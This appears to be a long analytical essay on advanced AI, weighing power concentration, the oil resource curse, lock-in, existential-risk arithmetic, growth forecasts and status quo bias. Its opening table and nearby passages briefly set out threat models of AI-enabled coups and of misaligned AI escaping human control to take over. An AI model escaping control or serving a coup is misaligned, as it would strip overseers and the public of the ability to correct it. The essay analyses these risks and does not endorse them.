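| | Who ends up with power? | Does anyone intend it? | What does it require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | A few owners and officials, or perhaps no humans | No | AI that can replace most people, and strong pressure to use it |
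| AI-enabled coup | One person or a small group | Yes, the plotters | Obedient AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and a way past existing checks |
| AI takeover | AI systems | The AI does | Misaligned AI that is capable enough to escape human control |

A society could suffer both a coup and an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who attempts such a coup would make an AI takeover easier, because they would have to trust AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to control those systems.

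Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, and it excludes gradual disempowerment. Torges counts a group as in control if it can choose civilisation's long-run direction and nobody can remove it. Most of the 23% comes from scenarios involving a head of government. Plans involving only the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8%, mainly because their own governments could see them becoming too powerful and stop them.

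Torges acknowledges that these numbers are mostly guesses. The estimate for an autocracy overtaking the democracies, for example, ranges from 2% to 10%. Nearly all the routes also depend on whether one country could gain enough of an advantage to dominate the rest, which Torges thinks is about 70% likely. If the true figure were 35%, the total would fall by almost half, to about one in eight, which would still be a very large risk of permanent rule by a tiny group.

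In 2026, the US government shut off two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, which lends some support to Torges's point about governments. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 21*, says Anthropic had asked two days earlier for a transparent legal process by which the government could block unsafe AI. Instead, officials acted on a Friday night, on verbal evidence. The shutdown shows that a government could restrain a leading AI company, but it is less reassuring about who would restrain the government, since the routes Torges considers most likely involve heads of state.

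### Larger organisations, run by fewer people

The economist Roger Myerson expects AI to concentrate power through changes in office work. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he divides workers into two groups that the Covid-19 pandemic made easy to see. "Networkers" could work from home because their jobs consisted of receiving information, thinking about it and sending more. "Caretakers" had to look after something in person.

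In Myerson's account, nineteenth-century motors replaced muscle power, while telegraphs and other electric circuits aided mental work. Large organisations then needed many more educated people to process information. Myerson suggests that this growing middle class may have helped democracy spread.

AI could reverse the trend, because developers can train it on examples of what networkers do. Companies and government departments would need fewer administrators, so a small number of people could run much larger organisations. Myerson fears that this would concentrate power globally and undermine political institutions unless people strengthen the local foundations of those institutions. He argued in earlier work that elected local governments give voters a supply of politicians who have already shown they can govern well, so national leaders face credible rivals.

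AI may weaken local government in particular. Agrawal and Fox (2026), in *The Smarter State?*, expect AI to make it easier for governments to enforce taxes and deliver services, but they think larger jurisdictions may gain more because they have more data. A small town could end up buying its administration from a national government or a company. Its services might improve while its council had less and less to decide.

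Myerson's history is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much office work contributed to democracy, because education, war and organised labour changed during the same period. The Soviet Union also had a large, literate class of administrators, and they didn't make it democratic. If networkers lose their jobs, democracy might weaken less than Myerson fears, especially where voters already have strong parties and courts.

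### What oil did to politics

Governments funded by oil revenue offer a partial test of these arguments, because they can operate without taxing most people's work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make this comparison in *Position*, which proposes a tax on the use of AI. They worry that a government funded by AI would have little incentive to meet its citizens' needs.

Political scientists call the harmful effect of such income on government the political resource curse. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015), a review of the research, finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. One analysis combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. From 1960 to 1979, authoritarian countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times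 as likely to become democratic as those with it.

Ross argues that the change happened because most oil-rich developing countries nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit. Afterwards, rulers could use it to cut taxes, fund public services and reward supporters, which left fewer people with a reason to demand a say in government.

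Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Villagers monitored public officials more after a treatment about taxation, but not after one about a windfall. In Brazil, a 10% rise in windfall-like transfers to town governments was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that federal auditors found, and with less educated candidates for mayor. Brazil was a democracy at the time, so elections alone didn't prevent the damage.

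Other researchers doubt that oil causes dictatorship, since something else, such as a country's colonial history, could explain why it has both. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time. They found no association between dependence on oil and minerals and the weakening of democracy.

In *The Big Oil Change* (2012), Andersen and Ross re-examined a later version of that analysis, which used data going back to 1800. Most of those years came before governments controlled the oil money. When they allowed the effect to differ after 1980, the curse reappeared. The political scientist Ranjit Lall reached the same conclusion in 2017 after filling gaps in the data with statistical estimates. Ross also notes that investors avoid badly governed countries, so these countries find and pump less oil than they otherwise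 would. This should make the curse look weaker than it is.

Researchers still disagree about whether there is a general political resource curse. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, think they may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also see no consensus, but find substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. This narrower claim is more reliable, and it suggests that AI revenue could help existing dictators stay in power. The effect on democracies is much less certain.

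### Why Norway stayed democratic

Norway has been pumping oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth* attributes this mainly to timing, since Norway was a well-functioning democracy long before it found oil. Politicians also gave up some direct control over the money. The central bank manages the oil fund for the finance ministry, and in 2001 the government gave the bank more independence.

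Other evidence supports this. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found apparent evidence of a curse when they didn't account for countries' earlier democratic institutions. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, finds that oil money hasn't fundamentally transformed politics in Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, though it may be too early to tell.

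Countries that become democratic after finding oil can later lose their democracy. Venezuela was already a major oil exporter under a dictatorship in the 1920s. It held competitive elections for four decades from 1958 before its elected leaders dismantled most of the checks on their power. Ross reports some evidence that oil stabilises rich democracies with strong institutions but helps break down poorer or weaker ones. Norway was in the first group, and the United States, where many leading AI companies are based, is too, although its institutions would have to withstand a much larger change.

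Norway also continued to depend on its citizens, most of whom kept ordinary jobs and paid high taxes. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik argue in *Impact of oil richness for the Norwegian economy* that the technical difficulty of drilling at sea encouraged productive work instead of a scramble for the oil money. Even Saudi Arabia needs people to staff its army and ministries. A government with advanced AI might need almost nobody, which has never been true of an oil state.

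If the treasury collects all the income from AI and sends everyone a cheque, people will be in much the same position as citizens of an oil state. If people instead own shares in AI companies directly and pay tax on their dividends, the government still has to raise money from them. The Indonesian experiment gives some reason to think they would then watch officials more closely. But a government that controlled the police could take the shares, so private ownership helps only as long as the government obeys the law.

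### Votes, watchdogs and open models

People might keep their vote after they lose their economic bargaining power. Retired people have already kept theirs, and politicians work hard to please them. Some elected politicians also still oppose the AI industry. City Journal (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building data centres, while Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, introduced a bill to let local communities veto them. The two agree on little else, so presumably both think voters care about the issue.

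Proposals like these show that voters can still get politicians' attention, but both came while workers and taxpayers were essential. Retired people's votes also count because officials run honest elections and soldiers obey the winners. If AI systems did those jobs, the right to vote would depend on whose instructions the systems followed. Companies could also gain influence over politicians well before then. Zuckerman (2026), in *AI’s railroad to corruption*, fears a return to the tainted American democracy of the late nineteenth century, when railway companies had enormous political power. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that even a crash in the AI industry could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

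AI could also help citizens monitor the powerful. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. It could read every bill and public contract and alert people when a politician broke a promise. Few people have time to do this themselves, which has long made it hard to hold governments to account. But the government would have AI too, and Agrawal and Fox expect it to help officials enforce taxes by giving them more information. Governments can also keep records secret, which citizens can't do. Better monitoring helps citizens only if they can get the information and punish any wrongdoing they find.

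The remaining hope, which has some basis, is that open models, which anyone can download and run, will stop a few people from controlling AI. Many capable models are already free, and Anthropic says the ability that led the government to shut off Anthropic's models was "widely available from other models". If rivals can soon match the best AI, it is harder for one group to get far ahead.

However, access to the most advanced models has been very unequal. Before the shutdown, Anthropic had limited Mythos to about fifty vetted organisations because it considered the model too dangerous to release. Computing power matters as much as the model. A family with one copy of an excellent model can't compete with a company running ten million copies. Irwin and colleagues point out that a handful of rich countries have most of the advanced chips and other countries have to rent them. Open models therefore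 spread knowledge and useful tools much more evenly than they spread power. They could also give dangerous abilities to terrorists, which makes it risky to rely on them as the main protection.

### Why people might not be able to undo it

People have reversed extreme inequality before. English peasants earned more after the Black Death because lords were short of workers. Britain's factory workers waited decades for higher pay, but they formed unions, and most working men had the vote by the end of the nineteenth century. Both groups had bargaining power because the rich and powerful needed their labor.

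Lock-in is a state of society that the people living in it can no longer change. Advanced AI could cause it by removing the usual ways in which regimes fall:

- Workers can bring a country to a halt by striking, but not if machines do their jobs.
- Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. In Petrograd in 1917 they joined the crowds, and the Tsar fell within days. Obedient robots wouldn't.
- Dictators die, and their successors often change course. A ruler could instead give lasting goals to the AI systems that run the country, which Torges counts as a form of control.
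- Foreign rivals can defeat a regime or tempt its people to leave. A regime that dominated the whole world would have no rivals.

A small change in a regime's yearly chance of falling makes a large difference to how long it lasts. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has only a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI cuts the yearly chance to 0.1%, the chance of lasting a century rises to 90%, and the regime would last a thousand years on average. People born centuries later would live under arrangements they had no part in choosing.

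Some losses of influence can be reversed. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that people can delegate a great deal to AI and keep the ability to take it back. They call disempowerment permanent only once people have no realistic means of restoring their influence. A society could let AI run its hospitals and power stations, for example, while people keep the skills and legal authority to replace it. No one has ever built a regime that couldn't fall, and one that relied on AI might fall because its rulers quarrelled or its AI systems malfunctioned.

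Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a coup because people would have time to see it happening and could use better AI to respond. That is true if they act early, but the evidence would become clearer as governments came to need people less. By the time the public was sure of the problem, it might have little power left to fix it. While governments still depend on workers and taxpayers, those people can demand legal limits on automated police or a share in the ownership of AI.

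## What the future holds with and without advanced AI

Concentrated wealth or power could make a society with advanced AI much worse than it needs to be. Whether it would be worse than a society without advanced AI depends on how the latter would turn out. That society would face some large problems, but it would also have some strong trends in its favour.

### Longer lives and fewer births

About 174,000 people die every day, or 63.6 million in 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026). By the usual estimates, heart disease and strokes cause about a third of deaths and cancer about a sixth. Nearly five million children under five die each year, most of them from infections or birth complications that doctors in rich countries can usually prevent or treat.

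Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) reports that global life expectancy has risen from 46 years in 1950 to about 74. It rose by about four months per year, despite sharp drops around 1960 and during the Covid-19 pandemic. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at age 80 or above by the late 2050s, compared with 17% in 1995. So ordinary progress will probably let most people reach old age, but it won't prevent deaths from old age. The yearly number of deaths is likely to double by 2100 because there will be many more old people.

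Poverty has fallen quickly too. Around 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, down from about 2.3 billion in 1990. Most of those who escaped it live in Asia, while most of those still in it live in sub-Saharan Africa, where several of the poorest economies have hardly grown. Assuming the global trend will continue would therefore be too optimistic.

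Falling birth rates are a less obvious threat. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier, and projected a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick now estimate a peak of 9 billion in 2056, and that women may already be having too few children to replace the present generation, according to a Chinese-language report by 红星新闻, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

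A shrinking population could eventually end growth in living standards. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from the common view that growth comes from new ideas and that ideas come from people. In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate is proportional to the population. If the population shrinks by a fraction *n* each year, growth shrinks at the same rate, and all the growth still to come adds up to a finite amount:

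long-run income per person = today's income × *e*^(*g*/*n*)

where *g* is the current growth rate. If both *g* and *n* are 1%, income levels off at 2.7 times today's. Growth of 2% a year would get there in fifty years and continue, but in this model nobody ever gets any richer than that. If ideas also become harder to find, as Jones thinks they do, income levels off only 60–90% above today's. Jones calls this outcome an "Empty Planet", because the population keeps falling towards zero.

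Income would level off rather than collapse, and it would take many decades to get near its ceiling. This outcome also depends on the population shrinking indefinitely, and Jones mentions that groups with high fertility might grow until they reversed the decline. But waiting is still risky for governments, because in the model even an ideal government can become unable to reverse the decline if it waits too long to raise birth rates.

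### How small risks add up

People in a future without advanced AI would also have to avoid destroying themselves. Background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe that continues while people change nothing. Keeping thousands of nuclear warheads ready to launch creates this kind of risk. Transition risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe from introducing a new technology. The first atomic test carried a transition risk because the explosion would have ignited the atmosphere if Teller's concern had been correct.

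If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Yearly risk | Over 50 years | Over a century | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 9.5% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Someone who cares only about survival might therefore accept a transition risk to get rid of a background risk. If a technology had a 5% chance of causing extinction but otherwise ended a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving would be higher with the technology than without it after about 51 years. If it removed only half of the background risk, it would take about a century to reach that point.

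Little evidence supports the popular figure of 0.1% for the chance that future generations won't exist. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) takes it from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Stern needed a number for this chance and assumed 0.1%.

The evidence is much better for natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that these have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year, or about 1 in 8,700 over a century. The estimate is based on the record of past catastrophes and on how long other mammal species typically survive, which is useful evidence because people can observe those species' extinctions.

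There is no such record for engineered diseases or nuclear war, so researchers rely on people's judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave personal estimates for the next century, which he thought could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Without AI, they add up to about a 9% chance of existential catastrophe. He put the chance from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. More than half of the 9% comes from dangers that Ord labelled "other" or "unforeseen".

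The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic method in 2022. It had specialists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions about ordinary events, spend months debating the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster estimated a 0.074% chance of extinction from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. The specialists' medians were 0.55% and 1%. After the debates, the two groups still differed by a factor of 100 on pathogens. Ord's figures should be higher than either group's because they include permanent collapse and dictatorship, but the two groups answered the same question, so definitions can't explain the gap between them.

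Removing these dangers could justify only a tiny transition risk this century if the superforecasters are right, but a risk of several percentage points if Ord is right and the new technology does remove them.

### Could faster growth be safer?

If background risk stayed at 0.1% a year, civilisation would last 1,000 years on average. A much longer future requires the risk to fall. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested that the risk might rise and then fall as people get richer. On this view, we live in a "time of perils", when people can already destroy themselves but aren't yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

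Faster progress could then help by shortening the dangerous period. A yearly risk of 0.2% adds up to an 18% chance of catastrophe over a century. Getting through the same stage of technology in fifty years, at the same yearly risk, would cut this to 9.5%. Stopping at that stage would be the worst choice, because the risk would continue every year until a catastrophe happened.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a reason to expect the risk to fall. In their model,

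consumption = *A* × *x*

yearly risk = *δ* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people don't give up for safety, and *δ* sets the overall scale of the risk. Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 2, the values in their simulation. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the risk doubles. If they keep their old standard of living and spend the rest on safety, *x* falls to a half and the risk is halved.

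Poor people prefer consumption to safety, so at first *x* stays at 1 and the risk rises. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they begin to buy safety. In the simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% now and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of never destroying itself.

The conclusion that faster growth lowers total risk needs several assumptions:

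- People can make themselves safer without becoming poorer than they already are (*β* is greater than *α*).
- The value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer. If relative risk aversion is 1 or less, the risk doesn't fall quickly enough and catastrophe is certain in the end.
- Progress speeds up in every field equally, so vaccines advance as fast as tools for making viruses.
- Governments choose roughly the best policy for trading consumption against safety.

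The main objection concerns the last assumption. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who complains that the model treats policy on existential risk as a single global decision that maximises everyone's utility. Real governments compete with each other, and a country that pays to prevent a pandemic gets only part of the benefit. Wealth does sometimes lead to more safety, as when rich countries cleaned up their air and rivers, but dirty air bothers voters every day. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million on specifically reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that this figure leaves out the cost of regulation and of work on smaller disasters, but they accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

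Another criticism, which *Summary: High risk, low reward* attributes to the philosopher David Thorstad, is that the 2020 model made consumption the source of the danger, when technology is a more plausible one. This criticism has less force now because the 2024 model makes technology the source.

The assumption about equal progress is the most important for AI, because building advanced AI faster wouldn't make politicians negotiate treaties faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival drops to zero. Their result also weakens when the danger comes from introducing technologies rather than living with them. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, hurrying brings any disaster forward without changing its probability, but if haste makes each technology more dangerous,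 hurrying can raise the total risk. A rushed transition to superintelligence seems closer to the second case.

Even if every assumption is granted, a sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises the chance of survival in the simulation by only 0.7 percentage points. A technology that produced this leap would make humanity less safe if it carried a one-off risk above about 1.1%. A technology that immediately ended the time of perils could carry a risk of up to 35% before it made humanity less safe. The case for accepting the danger of superintelligence to escape other dangers therefore depends on it permanently ending most of them.

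A later version of the model, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high. Someone could accept this and still want to delay a particular technology, so the model is a much better argument against halting technology in general.

### A century of medicine in ten years

Supporters of advanced AI expect it to do far more than reduce risk, and Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is one of the clearest statements of their hopes. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He expected it to prevent or cure most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan. In his hopeful scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, which would multiply their income sixfold in a decade.

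The results of 2026 support part of this. Williams reported that Anthropic's model Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it is hard to deny that AI can greatly speed up some kinds of research. But mathematics is unusually easy to speed up because a computer can check the answer. A medical researcher with a good idea still has to test whether it works in people.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on other tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and will need to do so often because the models improve quickly.

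The economic gains have been small so far, as Furman's estimates showed. This doesn't refute Amodei's predictions, which were about more powerful systems than today's, but it shows that impressive research results can arrive well before most people notice any improvement in their lives.

### The slowest step

Many economists expect the delay to continue because production involves "weak links", steps that limit output however much the others improve. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If companies had unlimited free software but still needed the same people, buildings and machines for everything else, the country would be only about 2% richer.

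Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that automation has raised growth mainly by replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. As machines take over more tasks and do them more cheaply, the tasks left to people increasingly determine total output. Coey's (2026) main forecast, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, is that AI will raise output by 4% by 2040, or less than 0.3% a year, with explosive growth perhaps becoming detectable some time after 2100.

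Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has the economy growing by 13% a year by 2040. The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) replies that growth will be at least 30% by then, because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Much of this disagreement is about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining tasks. An AI that could do all cognitive work would by definition remove many of the weak links, so Jones and Tonetti's slower forecasts are partly forecasts that such AI will take a long time to arrive, and are weaker evidence about what would happen once it did. Even then, building factories and power stations and getting legal approval would take time.

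Weak links may also cause AI's harms to arrive before its benefits. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that someone can do great damage by breaking a single link. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help a criminal hack a virology laboratory long before AI has automated enough of medicine to cure many diseases.

Clinical trials limit how much AI could speed up drug development. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, four in the laboratory and eight in trials. If AI reduced the laboratory work to a day, the trials would still take eight years. Some of that time is unavoidable, because doctors have to wait to see whether patients live longer or develop side effects. A drug against ageing would be especially slow to test.

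AI could still help drug development. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI picked better candidates and only eight in ten failed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. Trials can also go faster when people want them to. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, partly because companies overlapped stages of testing and governments covered the financial risk.

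Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of progress will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who cite clinical trials as an obstacle and stop there. They would rather ask how to speed up drug testing, for example with computer simulations, and how to reform the agencies that approve drugs. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly criticises Amodei's essays for listing areas of society to reimagine without examining what this would take.

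Some of the slowness is justified. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that seemed accurate when its developer tested it. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool was far cruder than current AI, but its failure shows why hospitals shouldn't rely on a developer's own tests.

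Kapoor and colleagues are probably right about the next decade or so. Their argument is less certain for superintelligence, which might run better trials, persuade regulators or find treatments so effective that small trials would be enough. It could run better trials and find such treatments within institutions that people control. If it changed institutions faster than people could follow, they might gain the medical benefits but lose the control that the slow institutions had protected.

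### How much could narrower AI deliver?

The benefit of superintelligence is only what it would add to the best alternative, which could include a great deal of AI. AlphaFold, for example, already saves biologists months of laboratory work by predicting the shapes of proteins, but it is a specialised system that cannot run a company or plan a coup.

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose ordinary research would cure it in 40 years, research with narrower AI in 25, and superintelligence in 15. Superintelligence would then prevent 250 million deaths compared with ordinary research, and 100 million compared with narrower AI. If governments also reformed clinical trials so that the cure with narrower AI came five years sooner, and superintelligence gained nothing from the reform, the second figure would fall to 50 million. These dates are invented, and 50 million deaths would still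 be a terrible loss, but that is a fifth of the number supporters might first claim.

Advanced AI could make even less difference to poverty. Doctors already know how to prevent most deaths of young children, and many countries have escaped extreme poverty without AI. Poor countries more often lack money, reliable electricity and competent government than new ideas. AI tutors and medical advice could help with some of this, but today's models can already provide a version of both. Superintelligence might produce much faster growth, but if it also replaced workers everywhere, poor countries could lose the advantage of cheap labour, which has helped them catch up.

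Superintelligence has a bigger advantage over narrower AI tools where nobody knows what to look for, because those tools still depend on people to choose the question and notice when an odd result matters. Curing ageing might require thousands of such decisions across many fields, and human scientists could take a century to make them. A superintelligence might also advise governments on avoiding war, which a narrower tool such as a protein model probably couldn't do.

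More general AI could also replace the researchers that a shrinking population would lose. Jones (2023) suggests in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the number of researchers may no longer limit growth once machines can produce ideas themselves. This might be the strongest economic reason never to give up advanced AI entirely. But it isn't much of a reason to hurry, since the world's population is still growing and may not peak for another thirty years.

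## Status quo bias and the burden of proof

Forecasts of a world with or without advanced AI are so uncertain that many people rely on a default. Some would leave things as they are unless AI's supporters can prove that it will help, while others would let development continue unless critics can prove that it will do harm. When neither side can prove much, people's conclusions depend almost entirely on which default they chose, so that choice needs its own justification.

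### Preferring what is already there

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They think this bias may explain much of the opposition to human enhancement, such as using genetic engineering to make people more intelligent.

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reports the classic experiments, in which 486 students answered a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. One question asked them to choose among four investments for money inherited from a great-uncle. When the inheritance came as cash, 32% chose municipal bonds. When the great-uncle had already put much of it into those bonds, 47% chose them, and when he had put it into one of the other investments, only 21% did. The students knew that switching would cost them almost nothing. Only 19 of them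 saw the version that started with municipal bonds, but most of the other questions showed the same pattern. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the questions with about 600 Americans and found strong support for the bias in all but the one about choosing a car's colour.

Some of this behaviour may be sensible, because a predecessor's decision might be a clue to what works. In another question, students had to divide water between a town and its farmers during a drought. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if the commissioner had given it 300,000.

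Status quo bias could help either side of the AI debate. Companies are already building more capable systems, so people who dislike change might oppose both superintelligence and a ban on developing it.

### Would less be better too?

Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to detect status quo bias. When someone thinks that increasing something would be bad, the test is to ask them whether decreasing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is better than anything near it. Most levels aren't the best one, so they should explain why this one is. If they can't, we have reason to suspect the bias.

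The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them. It also said it wouldn't want to shorten lives. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council needs to explain why the present maximum lifespan is about right.

Defenders of the status quo can sometimes pass the test. Making everyone four inches taller would have no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace their clothes and doorways. Making everyone four inches shorter would be just as inconvenient. These transition costs are a good enough reason to leave height alone.

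Suppose someone opposes any AI more capable than today's but wouldn't give up the AI that biologists and translators already use. They need to explain why the best level of AI happens to be the one that companies had reached by December 2026.

Many critics of AI can answer Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Some would happily have less AI, so they aren't claiming that the present level is best. Neither is the Future of Life Institute, which wants more AI tools of some kinds. Its position is closer to the view that more AI would be beneficial up to a point and then disastrous. Advanced AI would also be a very large change, and Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that their test is less decisive about such changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a peak.

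The test also applies to the speed of development. Anyone who thinks that both slower and faster development would be harmful should explain why the current pace, which is set by investment and chip production, happens to be the right one.

A more serious weakness is that the test treats increasing and decreasing the level of AI alike. A society with slightly too little AI can add more next year, but one that builds a superintelligence that escapes human control may never be able to go back. Someone could therefore believe that the ideal level of AI is higher than today's and still have good reason not to move towards it yet.

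Bostrom and Ord reply to arguments from risk that uncertainty includes unexpected benefits as well as unexpected harms, so it favours the status quo only if the expected harms outweigh the expected benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe couldn't have foreseen literature or humour, so it couldn't have counted them among the benefits.

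That is a fair warning against counting only the dangers we can picture. But the tribe in this story would become the more intelligent beings, whereas people who build a superintelligence would have to live alongside it. The Neanderthals were in a similar position when *Homo sapiens* arrived, and they died out.

### Poison in the water

A defender of the status quo can still say that the drawbacks of changing are too great. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to answer this objection with a two-stage story.

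Bostrom and Ord imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were at the start. It would be absurd to put the chemical back to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to end up with higher intelligence in this way, there is a strong initial case for using the therapy even if the chemical had never entered the water.

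The argument is clever because people who want to preserve the status quo accept the therapy at the first stage and leave it in place at the second. It works less well for advanced AI, because the therapy in the story is assumed to be safe.

Suppose that extinction is worth 0, a world that stays as good as today's is worth 100, and a disease will disable so many scientists that the world will fall to 80. Advanced AI would keep it at 100, but introducing the AI carries a 10% risk of extinction. Building it has an expected value of 90, compared with 80 without it, so people build it, and they survive. The scientists later recover, and with their help the world reaches 105. Nobody would want to switch the AI off and return to 100.

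Now suppose the disease never comes, and the world without AI stays at 100. Building AI offers a 90% chance of 105, an expected value of only 94.5. A consistent person could build the AI in the emergency, keep it afterwards, and still refuse to build it without an emergency. When the people in the story decide whether to keep the AI, they have already survived the dangerous part.

### Keeping good things because they exist

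Both tests assume that a preference for what exists needs further justification, such as transition costs. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen disagreed in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011). Though on the left, he defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He thought we should value a good thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for how much value it contains.

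*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used the material to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. If beauty were all that mattered, he should have done it. Many people feel that he shouldn't have, and Cohen's principle explains why.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) uses this principle to argue that favouring the status quo can be fully rational. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Job still has reason to wish he had kept the first ones, however wonderful the new ones are. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence could similarly say that either change would damage a way of life worth keeping. Nebel considers this only a partial defence, because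 the benefits of a change may still outweigh the reason to keep what exists.

The principle doesn't justify keeping everything that exists. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British drivers to the right-hand side of the road without accidents or expense. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left merely because Britain already drives on it. The principle also doesn't justify preserving injustice or harm, which Nebel thinks usually matter more than keeping valuable things.

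Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, raises a problem for the idea that existing things have extra value. Suppose an existing thing is worth 100, plus 20 because it exists, and a possible replacement is worth 110. We should refuse the swap, since 110 is less than 120. But if someone makes the swap anyway, the replacement exists and gains the extra 20, for a total of 130. We should then be glad about something we were right to oppose. Bader thinks it would be better to say that existing things have a status we should respect, rather than an extra quantity of value.

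### Should a richer culture replace an old one?

Imagine an island of 20,000 people with their own language, a lively tradition of songs and boat-building, and enough to eat. Advanced AI would make the islanders ten times richer and give them far more music, books and careers to choose from. It would also draw them into a global culture, and within two generations nobody would speak their language or build their boats. Suppose even the islanders agree that the new culture would be better.

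If only the total value matters, people should exchange their culture's songs for better ones without regret. That seems wrong, because they would lose the particular songs they have, and a culture's value doesn't depend only on how much good art it contains. Nebel includes cultures among the things we have reason to preserve even if equally good or slightly better ones would replace them.

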